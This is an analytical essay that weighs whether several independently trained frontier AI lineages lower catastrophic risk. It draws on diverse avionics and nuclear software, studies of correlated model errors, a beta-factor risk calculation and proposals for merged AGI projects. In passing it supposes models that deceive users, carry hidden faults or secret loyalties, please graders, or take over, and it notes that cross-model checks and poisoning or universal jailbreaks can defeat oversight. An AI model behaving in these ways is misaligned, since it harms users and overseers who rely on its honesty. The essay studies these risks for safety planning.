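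A second version usually costs less because the versions share some of the work. The table gives an illustration in which the first version costs 100:

| Work | First version | Added by a second | Added by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Design and coding | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Testing | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Comparing results and switching | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 60 |

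Later versions are cheaper to test because they can reuse the same test cases, and engineers can find many mistakes by looking for disagreements between versions. But anything the versions share can also make them fail together. If a second team in this example wrote its own requirements, its version would cost 90 instead of 70 but would be less likely to repeat a mistake in the first team's requirements. Airbus paid for some of this protection by giving its two types of computer different functional specifications.

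Competing AI developers would save less than this, because they share neither a specification nor most of their tests.

Some costs continue for as long as the system is in use. When a requirement changes, engineers have to change, test and certify every version it affects. Airlines need spares for both types of Airbus computer, and pilots have to learn how the aircraft behaves when it falls back on a simpler mode. Keeping designs different can also mean giving up a better tool. On the A340, Airbus generated part of the primary computers' code automatically, which made changes quicker and safer. Briere and colleagues report that it had the secondary computers' code written by hand to keep the two different. Airbus later used automatic coding for both, with different tools.

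### Failures that redundancy causes

A system that compares two versions of a program can stop working because they disagree. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 hours, at different times. If the computer shuts down whenever they disagree, it will shut down about twice in 1,000 hours, although either version alone would have gone wrong only once. The extra shutdowns are worthwhile if another computer can take over and a wrong command would be worse than none.

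The programs can also disagree when neither is wrong, because sensors are slightly inaccurate and the channels run at slightly different times. Airbus engineers must therefore set the permitted difference wide enough to avoid needless shutdowns and narrow enough to catch dangerous errors. Traverse and colleagues acknowledge that tuning these checks has been difficult, and that too many alerts can burden an airline.

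A checking channel can also fail without anyone noticing, because its failure has no effect until the channel it checks goes wrong. Airbus computers test themselves when the crew powers up the aircraft, at least once a day. An AI model that checks another would need similar tests, because if it stopped recognising dangerous actions it would raise no alarms, just as it would if the other model were behaving well.

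### Where engineers used diversity and what regulators credited

The four systems differ in how much their designers separated, but each has a simpler way to carry out its most important function:

| System | What differed | What stayed common | Main extra cost | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 | Computers, teams, functional specifications and software | Specification language and many sensors | Four software packages and two types of computer | Helped on one A320 flight and one A340 flight |
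| Boeing 777 | Processors, compilers and simpler backups | Source code of the main program | Three types of processor, plus analogue and mechanical backups | Protection against faulty chips and compilers, but not against a mistake in the main program |
| Space Shuttle | Backup program and its contractor | Model of computer | A second program that had to stay in step with the first | Delayed the first launch, never needed in flight |
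| Sizewell B | Computers in one system and none in the other | The operator's analysis of what could go wrong | A second protection system | Less reliance on software that is hard to prove safe |

The engineers accepted the cost of diversity where losing a function could kill people and testing alone could not give enough confidence. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, likewise links the use of diversity to the uncertainty and the consequences of failure, and notes that other safeguards may be better value if diverse software is ineffective or too expensive. Boeing's choice to focus on one well-tested program and keep simpler backups outside it fits this advice.

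Aviation regulators gave little automatic credit for separate software. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) explains that the aviation software standard of the time did not require diversity and described the protection diversity gives as "not usually measurable". A manufacturer seeking credit for diversity had to persuade the regulator. Airbus did not use diversity to justify less work on each program. Slides by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris (2004) on the same Airbus system show that even its last-resort backup earned no credit towards certification.

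Nuclear regulators went further and could require diversity. If a shared software fault might disable a safety function, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expected a plant to have another way to perform that function that the same fault was unlikely to affect. Its current guidance, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), also lets applicants use risk analysis to argue for other solutions. The approach may differ from aviation's partly because a reactor, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually shut down safely.

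If AI regulators followed these engineers' example, they would not let a developer do less testing because a rival's model existed. They might also accept a much weaker system as a backup for a few essential functions. A hospital that had to stop using a faulty frontier model could keep its appointments running with a weaker model or ordinary software. This would cost far less than a second frontier lineage, although a weak model might not detect a flaw that a stronger one had hidden.

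### One authority over all the versions

In all four cases, a single organisation could decide what had to differ. Airbus found that this control became more important as the number of component suppliers shrank, because two teams that chose their parts independently became more likely to choose some of the same ones. Traverse and colleagues describe how Airbus stopped relying on the "random" dissimilarity of independent choices and had the two teams talk to each other and agree to use different components.

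Airbus could ask one team to accept a slightly worse component because the whole aircraft would benefit. Competing AI laboratories have nobody who can ask this of them. Each chooses its own data, chips and training methods, and may keep those choices secret, so two laboratories can make the same choice without knowing it. Even if they found out, neither would want to give up a better method and leave it to the other.

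A deployer can do some of this coordination for its own systems. *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026), a set of slides on using AI in aircraft, raises a vote as one possible safeguard for a virtual co-pilot. An aircraft manufacturer that wanted such a vote could require its suppliers to train on different data and use different methods, then test the models together. A company that buys two general-purpose models has much less influence over how their developers build them.

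## Whether another lineage lowers or raises total risk

Nobody can make competing AI developers build their models differently, so the protection a second lineage gives depends on how different the models happen to be. Tests of how often models give the same wrong answers offer some evidence, but they do not measure catastrophic failures, so they cannot establish how much an extra lineage would help. A simple calculation shows that the answer depends on how much of the danger comes from harms that a single failing lineage is enough to cause. Under its assumptions, a second lineage lowers total risk if that share is less than half, and a third lowers it only if the share is close to zero.

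### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

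Buying models from two companies instead of one reduced shared errors only slightly. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. This agreement rose by about 5 points with each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. The strongest models, which deployers most want as replacements for one another, therefore tended to share more of their mistakes.

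Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as capability rose. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty probably does not explain most of the trend.

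Models' errors also overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the models' overlap may be unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

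At a correlation of ρ, the average of k equally good estimates is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent forecasts, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. Adding many more models hardly helps. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, errors correlated at 0.59 between different models. Thirty such estimates would be worth only 1.65 independent ones.

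The evidence that better models fail more alike is mixed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. But in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The difference may come from the tasks, since a program can go wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that most models failed, where strong models would be most likely to fail together.

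### Votes, checks and questions nobody gets right

A vote among models achieves only part of the reliability gain that independent failures would allow. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if their failures were independent. With three programs, the share was already 43%. When all five programs came from the same model, it was only 24%, so using different models helped.

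In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents from several developers. The agents produced 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

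A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. More than half of the 387 comes from one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average would be about 173. The vote therefore protected mainly against one unusually bad version and helped much less against the common mistake.

A correct model does not help if the others outvote it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

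Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge from another company may not solve this. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked than a checker from the same family did. That comparison was small, with six arrangements and two different judges, so it is mainly a reason not to assume that another company's model will make different errors.

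For a harm that occurs only if every lineage fails, the closest measurement is how often every model is wrong on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The overlap in errors between pairs of models would have predicted only about 2.1%, so even an accurate measure of how often two lineages fail together can understate how often a larger group will.

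Of the 54 problems that Chen's best model missed, 17, or nearly a third, were missed by every other model too. In a smaller programming test, the share was 5 of 11. But on 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. The format seems to explain much of this difference. When Chen removed the options from 79 science questions, the number that every model got wrong rose from none to ten. Multiple-choice tests may therefore hide shared failures, because at least one model in a large group will often pick the right option even if none could answer without the options.

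Some of Chen's 17 failures could be grading errors. The best model's score of 83.6% seems low for a leading model on this test, and an earlier version of the grader wrongly marked down models that gave long answers.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often describe overlapping failures with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each system's failures comes from a common cause that makes all the systems fail together, and that the rest are independent. Chen uses the same kind of formula for questions that every model gets wrong.

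For AI lineages, a common cause might be an attack that works on them all. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers could cover AI agents, describes how attackers might poison training data that all developers use, find a jailbreak that works on every model, or exploit a flaw in a protocol that nearly all agents rely on.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that β is 0.3 and each lineage has a failure chance of about 5% a year. A common cause then makes every lineage fail with probability c = 0.3 × 5% = 1.5%. Each lineage also fails by itself with probability q = 0.7 × 5% = 3.5%. With n lineages, the chance that at least one fails is

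1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ,

and the chance that all fail is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

| Lineages | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 1.5% |

The figure for one lineage is slightly below 5% because both kinds of failure can happen in the same year. With a second lineage, the chance that all fail drops by about two thirds. A third lineage hardly changes it, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

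The 30% is close to the share of the best model's mathematics errors that every other model also made, but that does not make it an estimate. The fact that some problems are too hard for every model is little evidence of whether two models would both try to deceive their users, or whether thieves would steal both in the same year.

### The break-even point for a second and third lineage

To combine the two columns, let w be the share of danger that comes from one-is-enough harms, weighted by how much damage they would do. The rest comes from all-must-fail harms. Total risk is then

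w × (chance that at least one fails) + (1 − w) × (chance that all fail).

With a single lineage, both chances are 4.9%, so total risk is 4.9% whatever w is.

Adding a second lineage with the same failure rate lowers the chance that every lineage fails in a given year by exactly as much as it raises the chance that at least one does. Over 1,000 years, two lineages that each fail in about 49.5 years have 99 failures between them. Both fail in about 16 of those years, which accounts for 32 failures, and the other 67 happen in years when only one fails. At least one lineage therefore fails in about 83 years, 33.5 more than with a single lineage, while the years in which every lineage fails drop by 33.5, from 49.5 to 16. If failures coincided more often, both lineages would fail in more years and the number of years with at least one failure would fall by the same amount, because the two counts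 always add up to 99.

The second lineage therefore lowers total risk only if w is less than one half. The correlation between failures affects how much the second lineage changes the risk, but not whether it raises or lowers it. In this example, each chance changes by 3.3 percentage points. If β were 0.9, each would change by only about half a point.

A third lineage raises the chance that at least one fails by 3.2 points but lowers the chance that all fail by only 0.12 points. It reduces total risk only if w is below 0.12 / (0.12 + 3.2), or about 3.5%. This threshold always equals q, the chance that a lineage fails by itself, so the more reliable lineages are, the harder it is to justify a third. For a fourth, the threshold is about 0.1%.

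| Share of one-is-enough harms, w | Total risk, one lineage | Two lineages | Three lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% |

Some harms belong in neither group because they grow with the number of people who use the faulty model. If two lineages each serve half the market, a fault in one does half as much damage, but twice as many lineages can have faults. The average damage is unchanged, so these harms should not count towards w, although smaller, more frequent accidents may be easier to recover from than one large one.

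### Rivalry and imperfect protection

The calculation so far assumes that the first lineage is as safe with a competitor as without one, which most of the racing models contradict. Suppose rivalry raises every kind of failure by half, so that each lineage's chance of failing goes from about 5% to 7.4%. With β still at 0.3, the chance that at least one of two lineages fails is 12.2%, and the chance that both fail is 2.5%. The second lineage now lowers total risk only if w is below

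(4.9 − 2.5) / (12.2 − 2.5),

or about 25%. Once rivalry changes the failure rate, correlation also affects the threshold:

| Share of failures with a common cause, β | Highest w at which a second lineage helps, without rivalry | With failures up by half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 50% | A second lineage never helps |

If lineages share most of their failures, a second one provides little protection to offset the extra danger from racing. The measured overlap between models therefore matters more to someone who expects a strong racing effect. With β at 0.3, a second lineage would no longer help, whatever the value of w, if rivalry raised each lineage's failure chance above about 13%.

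Rivals can also make one another safer by finding faults or sharing methods. If that reduced each lineage's failure chance to about 4%, a second lineage would lower total risk as long as w was below 68%.

The most important assumption is that a sound lineage really does prevent an all-must-fail harm. Suppose it succeeds only with probability s. The second lineage then helps, without rivalry, if

w < 1 − 1/(2s).

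When s = 1, the threshold is the original 50%. It falls to 33% if the sound lineage succeeds three times in four, and to zero if it succeeds half the time. Adding a second lineage can nearly double the number of occasions on which exactly one model needs stopping, so the sound lineage has to stop more than half of those failures to break even.

The sound lineage succeeds only if it detects the fault, people trust its output over the faulty lineage's, and they act in time. A deployer who uses just one model for a task gets no check from a second lineage elsewhere in the market. Setting s = 1 therefore assumes that deployers or governments have already paid to set up these checks.

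The calculation also treats both lineages as equally reliable. If the first fails 5% of the time and a newcomer fails 10% of the time, independently, the newcomer lowers total risk only if w is below 32%.

### More draws from the urn

A common argument against having more AGI projects compares each one to a draw from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. If one dangerous AI could do irreparable damage, people should draw as rarely as possible and inspect each AI carefully before drawing again. Racing would increase the risk by putting more dangerous AIs in the urn, but the argument holds even if nobody races.

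The urn argument depends on attack being easier than defence. If a hostile AI could kill people or extort power from them even if an equally strong AI was protecting them, nearly all serious harms would be one-is-enough harms. In the calculation, w would be close to 1, and every added lineage would raise total risk.

One reply is that an extra developer adds little risk once several exist. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and the first one built determines the outcome for everyone, with a 90% chance of disaster. The risk of disaster is then 72% with one developer, 86% with two and 89% with three. The third adds only about 3 points because one of the other two would very probably have built a superintelligence anyway.

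That reply works only if the risk is already very high. In the beta-factor example, the third lineage adds 3.2 percentage points to the chance that at least one fails, almost as much as the 3.3 points the second adds. The reply also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, so later developers effectively make no further draws. If each developer could cause a separate disaster, the risk would shrink much more slowly.

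Another lineage could lower total risk if it turns out safe and helps make later ones safer. A laboratory that learned how to align its models could share the method, or use those models to test other laboratories' systems. It could also produce evidence that standard training leads models to seek power, which might persuade its rivals and governments to change course. Having more laboratories increases the chance that one will do this. But a company might keep a valuable alignment method secret, and evidence about a model's intentions could be too technical or ambiguous to persuade anyone.

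A second lineage that lowers total risk now could raise it later, as models improve. Today's models can do only limited damage before people stop them, so when a second developer exposes a fault, there is still time to act on it. If a future model could design a devastating weapon within days, a sound model elsewhere might not help in time.

Counting developers is an imperfect way to count draws, because a developer makes a new draw each time it trains a model. A company that hurriedly trains six models a year could take more chances than three companies that each train one and test it thoroughly.

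### Money costs and missing measurements

A lineage that lowers total risk may still cost more than the reduction is worth. With w at 20%, the second lineage in the example reduces yearly risk by 2 percentage points. If it costs $20 billion a year, within the range estimated earlier for frontier development, it pays for itself only if the harm would cost at least $1 trillion. The third lineage raises risk at that value of w, so it can't be justified as protection, however large the potential damage. With w at 1%, the third lineage does reduce risk, but by so little that the harm would have to cost about $24 trillion for the lineage to pay for itself.

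The cost of a new lineage should include its computing, staff, data and security, as well as outside evaluation and running a second model as a check. Duplicated experiments count in full because the resources could have been used for something else. The total should exclude the cost of serving customers who would otherwise have used another model, and any spending the developer would have made anyway. Any gain to society from lower prices or better products reduces the net cost. The failure rate should account for racing and thinly spread safety work, so a separate charge for them would count the same danger twice.

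Nobody has measured the main inputs for catastrophic failures: how likely a lineage is to fail, what fraction of its failures would share a cause with other lineages' failures, how much rivalry changes either number, and how much of the danger comes from harms that one lineage's failure is enough to cause. Test scores alone cannot fill these gaps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* argues that a useful audit has to check any measure of similarity against the type of failure that matters, and catastrophes are too rare for that check.

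The chance that a sound lineage catches a faulty one is easier to study. Researchers could plant known faults in one lineage's models, have other lineages' models inspect their work, and count how many faults the inspecting models find in time. The result would apply only to faults that researchers can think of and safely imitate. But if other lineages caught fewer than half of even these, a second lineage would be hard to justify as protection.

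## What merging into fewer projects would save and lose

The case for a second or third lineage also depends on what would replace it. Governments could merge the leading laboratories into one national or allied project, or set up an international one, or a few developers could stay separate but share the most expensive parts of their work. All three could save money, and some could slow the race. The surest way to save is to train fewer base models, but that also removes most of the protection several lineages provide.

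### One Western project

People who propose a single project want different things from it. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that the technology is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies. The partnership could eventually absorb the other developers, reducing the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

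In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar define centralising as merging all Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. Either would end the race between Western companies, but they think the benefit might be modest. Teams inside one project could still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without a merger. Competition also gives companies a reason to publish safety research, to look more responsible than their rivals.

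It is unclear how a merger would affect the race with China. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for a pause later. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own developers. Suppose pooled chips speed up the American project by six months, bureaucracy delays it by three, and a Chinese merger speeds up China's by four. The American lead would then shrink by one month. A pause might also become politically harder if the government justified the merger as a way to beat China, as the commission's proposal would.

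Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentration of power. A monopoly can keep its best models for itself and sell weaker ones at a high price, while a company with rivals would lose customers if it did that. A single project would also work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. At the extreme, a small group could use the project's models to seize permanent control. A charter could limit what the project may do, but the project's leaders might ignore it once they were powerful enough. Competition is a more reliable limit because a company can't choose to have no rivals.

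They conclude that centralising is probably harmful, though they are very uncertain. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. Their conclusion partly reflects their view that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. One reader objected that the risk of people using AI to seize power matters only if people, rather than the AI, end up in control. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely should therefore give more weight to whichever arrangement is easier to slow down.

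### A slower project that takes fewer gambles

John Wentworth, a reader of the note, argued that centralising would greatly slow AI progress, and that this was the most important consideration. Davidson and Hadshar had counted bureaucracy against a merger because it could shrink the lead over China. But if alignment research needs time, a slow project could be safer. Davidson and Hadshar replied that this position was reasonable, but they would rather have a competent project that deliberately put safety first than one that was slow at everything.

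Wentworth's example was nuclear fusion, which had many projects in the 1960s. In his account, progress nearly stopped after funding concentrated on one large design. Another reader thought fusion was simply hard and that the difficulty led to centralisation. The Manhattan Project is not a clear counterexample, because almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it began.

Other readers disagreed about whether merging would slow AI development or speed it up. One noted that a project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and failed training runs, so a single project would probably be less well run than the best of several competitors. Another expected a monopoly to raise prices and hold down researchers' wages, which would give it more money to spend on faster development. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

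A single project would also be easier to pause, because fewer people would have to agree. If its researchers saw signs that a model was deceiving them, they could investigate without losing ground to a Western rival. A government could order several companies to stop, but it would first need the legal power to do so and a way to check that they had all stopped.

One of the note's defenders gave a different reply to the previous section's urn argument, which objects that more projects mean more gambles. The defender preferred five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. This preference assumes that the two successful projects could protect people from the other three. Later in the same discussion, a commenter, apparently Davidson, expressed more concern about racing and thought two projects were probably better than one, but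 also better than six.

Much depends on who would run the project. One reader expected the Trump administration to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a project under direct US government control could damage national security more than the status quo does if it were not cautious and secure enough. The West would then have less to fall back on, because it would have no other lineage.

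### An international project modelled on Intelsat

An international project could keep one government from controlling the most powerful AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models one on Intelsat, through which several countries built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. Countries that made the same promise without joining would receive a share of the project's equity and cheap, restricted access to its models.

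The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give a model or whether to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. No major decision could pass without the United States, because all other countries together would have at most 48% of the votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that limiting foreign influence to a few decisions is meant to make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

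Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to a switch that could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, so that no country could take the model for itself. These checks are stronger than a promise in a national charter because several governments would have a reason and the means to enforce them. But they are untested, and Forethought describes the series as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

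The proposal's author tentatively considers it the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. An organisation strong enough to restrain its members could also become hard for them to control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single signatory country.

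The project would hire "one or more companies" to develop its AI, and how many it hired would matter most for independence. A single company would give the members one frontier lineage, however many governments supervised it, while hiring a second could let them keep another. But the plan also calls for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to secure a lead. A project with enough chips for one run at ten times the normal size could instead do two at five times, so keeping a second lineage would mean giving up some of that lead.

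### One base model for many companies

Davidson and Hadshar also suggest centralising only the most dangerous stage. A single project would do pre-training (called base training in earlier sections) and safety testing, and would then have to share its models with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. According to a comment under the note, more than five companies would build products, and the project could not sell services, lobby politicians or do anything else outside its task. Only the project could increase the computing used for pre-training.

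This would remove most duplicated base training and still give deployers a choice of suppliers. It would also stop Western companies from racing to train ever larger base models, though they could still race in later training. Power would be less concentrated than under a full monopoly, provided the restrictions held.

However, every product would belong to the same lineage. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that each product has about a 5% chance of failing in a year, and that 90% of that risk comes from the shared base. Five products would then have a 4.5% chance of all failing together, compared with 1.6% for two separately trained lineages. If only half the risk came from the base, the chance would be 2.5%, still higher than with two lineages. Nobody knows how much of the risk would actually come from the base. A poisoned document could affect the base model and everything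 built on it, but a habit of pleasing graders may come from later training, which the companies would do separately.

The comment's plan would also let the project do whatever later training it needed to produce AI agents for its own research. Those agents might be the most capable in the West and would help build the next base model. No company would have an independently trained model of similar strength to check them with. The plan would therefore preserve less variety among these research agents, where a hidden fault could do the most damage, than among customer products.

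### Developers that share some of the work

Developers could stay separate and share something smaller than a base model. Experiments are the most attractive thing to share because they use most of a laboratory's research computing. If two developers each spent $20 billion a year on research computing, 85% of it on experiments, sharing half of the experiments would save $8.5 billion of their combined $40 billion. But they would then rely on more of the same methods. If that raised the share of failures with a common cause from 30% to 60%, the chance that both lineages failed in the same year would rise from 1.6% to 3.0%, compared with a 4.9% chance of failure for a single lineage.

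Sharing safety tests, reports of attacks or guarded buildings would save less than sharing weights, but would also do less to make the models alike. To limit how far a leader can pull ahead, Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would spread power more evenly, but any rival that built on those weights would join the leader's lineage.

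Governments could also reduce the number of developers without going down to one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. In an account from the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a public project that puts safety first, because private competitors may respond by becoming more careful, though this would add a lineage. Their model, like the other racing models, leaves out the protection that several lineages provide, so the best number of developers could be higher than it suggests.

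Critics fear that arrangements among a few large developers would mainly protect those developers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest companies. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a broader request for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. It quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging".

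Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of this. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law, but adds that the statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a law protecting joint research offers only partial protection. Most competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

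The critics' concern matters for diversity as well as prices. If three developers share tests, buildings and experiments, each pays less to stay at the frontier, while a newcomer outside the group still pays the full cost. Sharing could keep three lineages going and make a fourth less likely. Opening the shared tests and safety research to any developer would reduce this problem and cost the group little.

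### Two lineages inside one organisation

A merged project could still maintain several lineages. One reader of the note liked AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a coalition that would develop several AGIs together, for example by training them at the same time on separate computer clusters. The reader saw this mainly as a way to limit concentration of power, but it could also preserve independence. One organisation could even require more difference between lineages than a market produces, as Airbus did when it had two teams agree to use different components.

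To keep the two lineages separate, each team would have to train its own base model from scratch on differently selected data, and neither could train on the other's outputs. The organisation would also need to restrict transfers of staff and methods between the teams. If AI agents did much of the research, each lineage would need its own agents, because an agent that worked on both could introduce the same fault into each. Outside testers could regularly check how often the two models failed on the same tasks and whether each could find faults planted in the other.

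Such rules would be under constant pressure. Dropping the weaker lineage would save billions of dollars at once, while keeping it would help only if the stronger one failed. When one team found a better training method, managers would want the other to adopt it. Competing companies resist this because each wants to survive, but a team inside a larger organisation may have no power to refuse. A law could require two lineages, much as nuclear regulators can require a second way to shut down a reactor. An international project could hire two companies and treat closing either lineage as a major decision, which the United States could not make alone.

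Two lineages inside one organisation would share an owner, even if they were otherwise well separated. If the organisation's leaders wanted a model that was secretly loyal to them, they could order both teams to build one. A mistaken rule about how models should behave could also affect both lineages. Keeping two lineages can protect against accidents of training, but much less against the people in charge.

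### Savings and losses compared

The table assumes that the national, allied and international projects each train one lineage unless it states otherwise.

| Arrangement | Costs it reduces | Costs that remain or are uncertain | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national or allied project | Racing at home, duplicated training, thinly spread safety work | Racing with China, security, deployers' use of weaker foreign models | A second Western lineage, outside critics and a check on power |
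| International project | Racing among members, duplicated training, thinly spread safety work | Racing with non-members, security across several countries, deployers' use of weaker models from non-members | A second lineage among members, and some speed in major decisions |
| Shared base training, separate products | Duplicated base training, racing to train larger base models | Racing in later training, testing of each product, security wherever companies hold copies, deployers' choice of less-tested products | Independence of the base model |
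| A few developers that share research and facilities | Some duplicated experiments, thinly spread safety work, some security costs | Racing, unless they also agree on pace, and deployers' choice of weaker models | Some differences in method, and an easier start for newcomers |
| One organisation with two lineages | Racing at home, some duplicated experiments, thinly spread safety work | Racing with China, a second set of training runs, security, deployers' use of weaker foreign models | Protection against bad or mistaken leaders |

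Merging would help least with the problem of deployers choosing weaker models. Competition now keeps prices down, but a single Western project could charge far more than it costs to run its models. Companies that already use Chinese open-weight models to save money would then have a stronger reason to do so, unless governments banned their use or required the project to keep its prices low.
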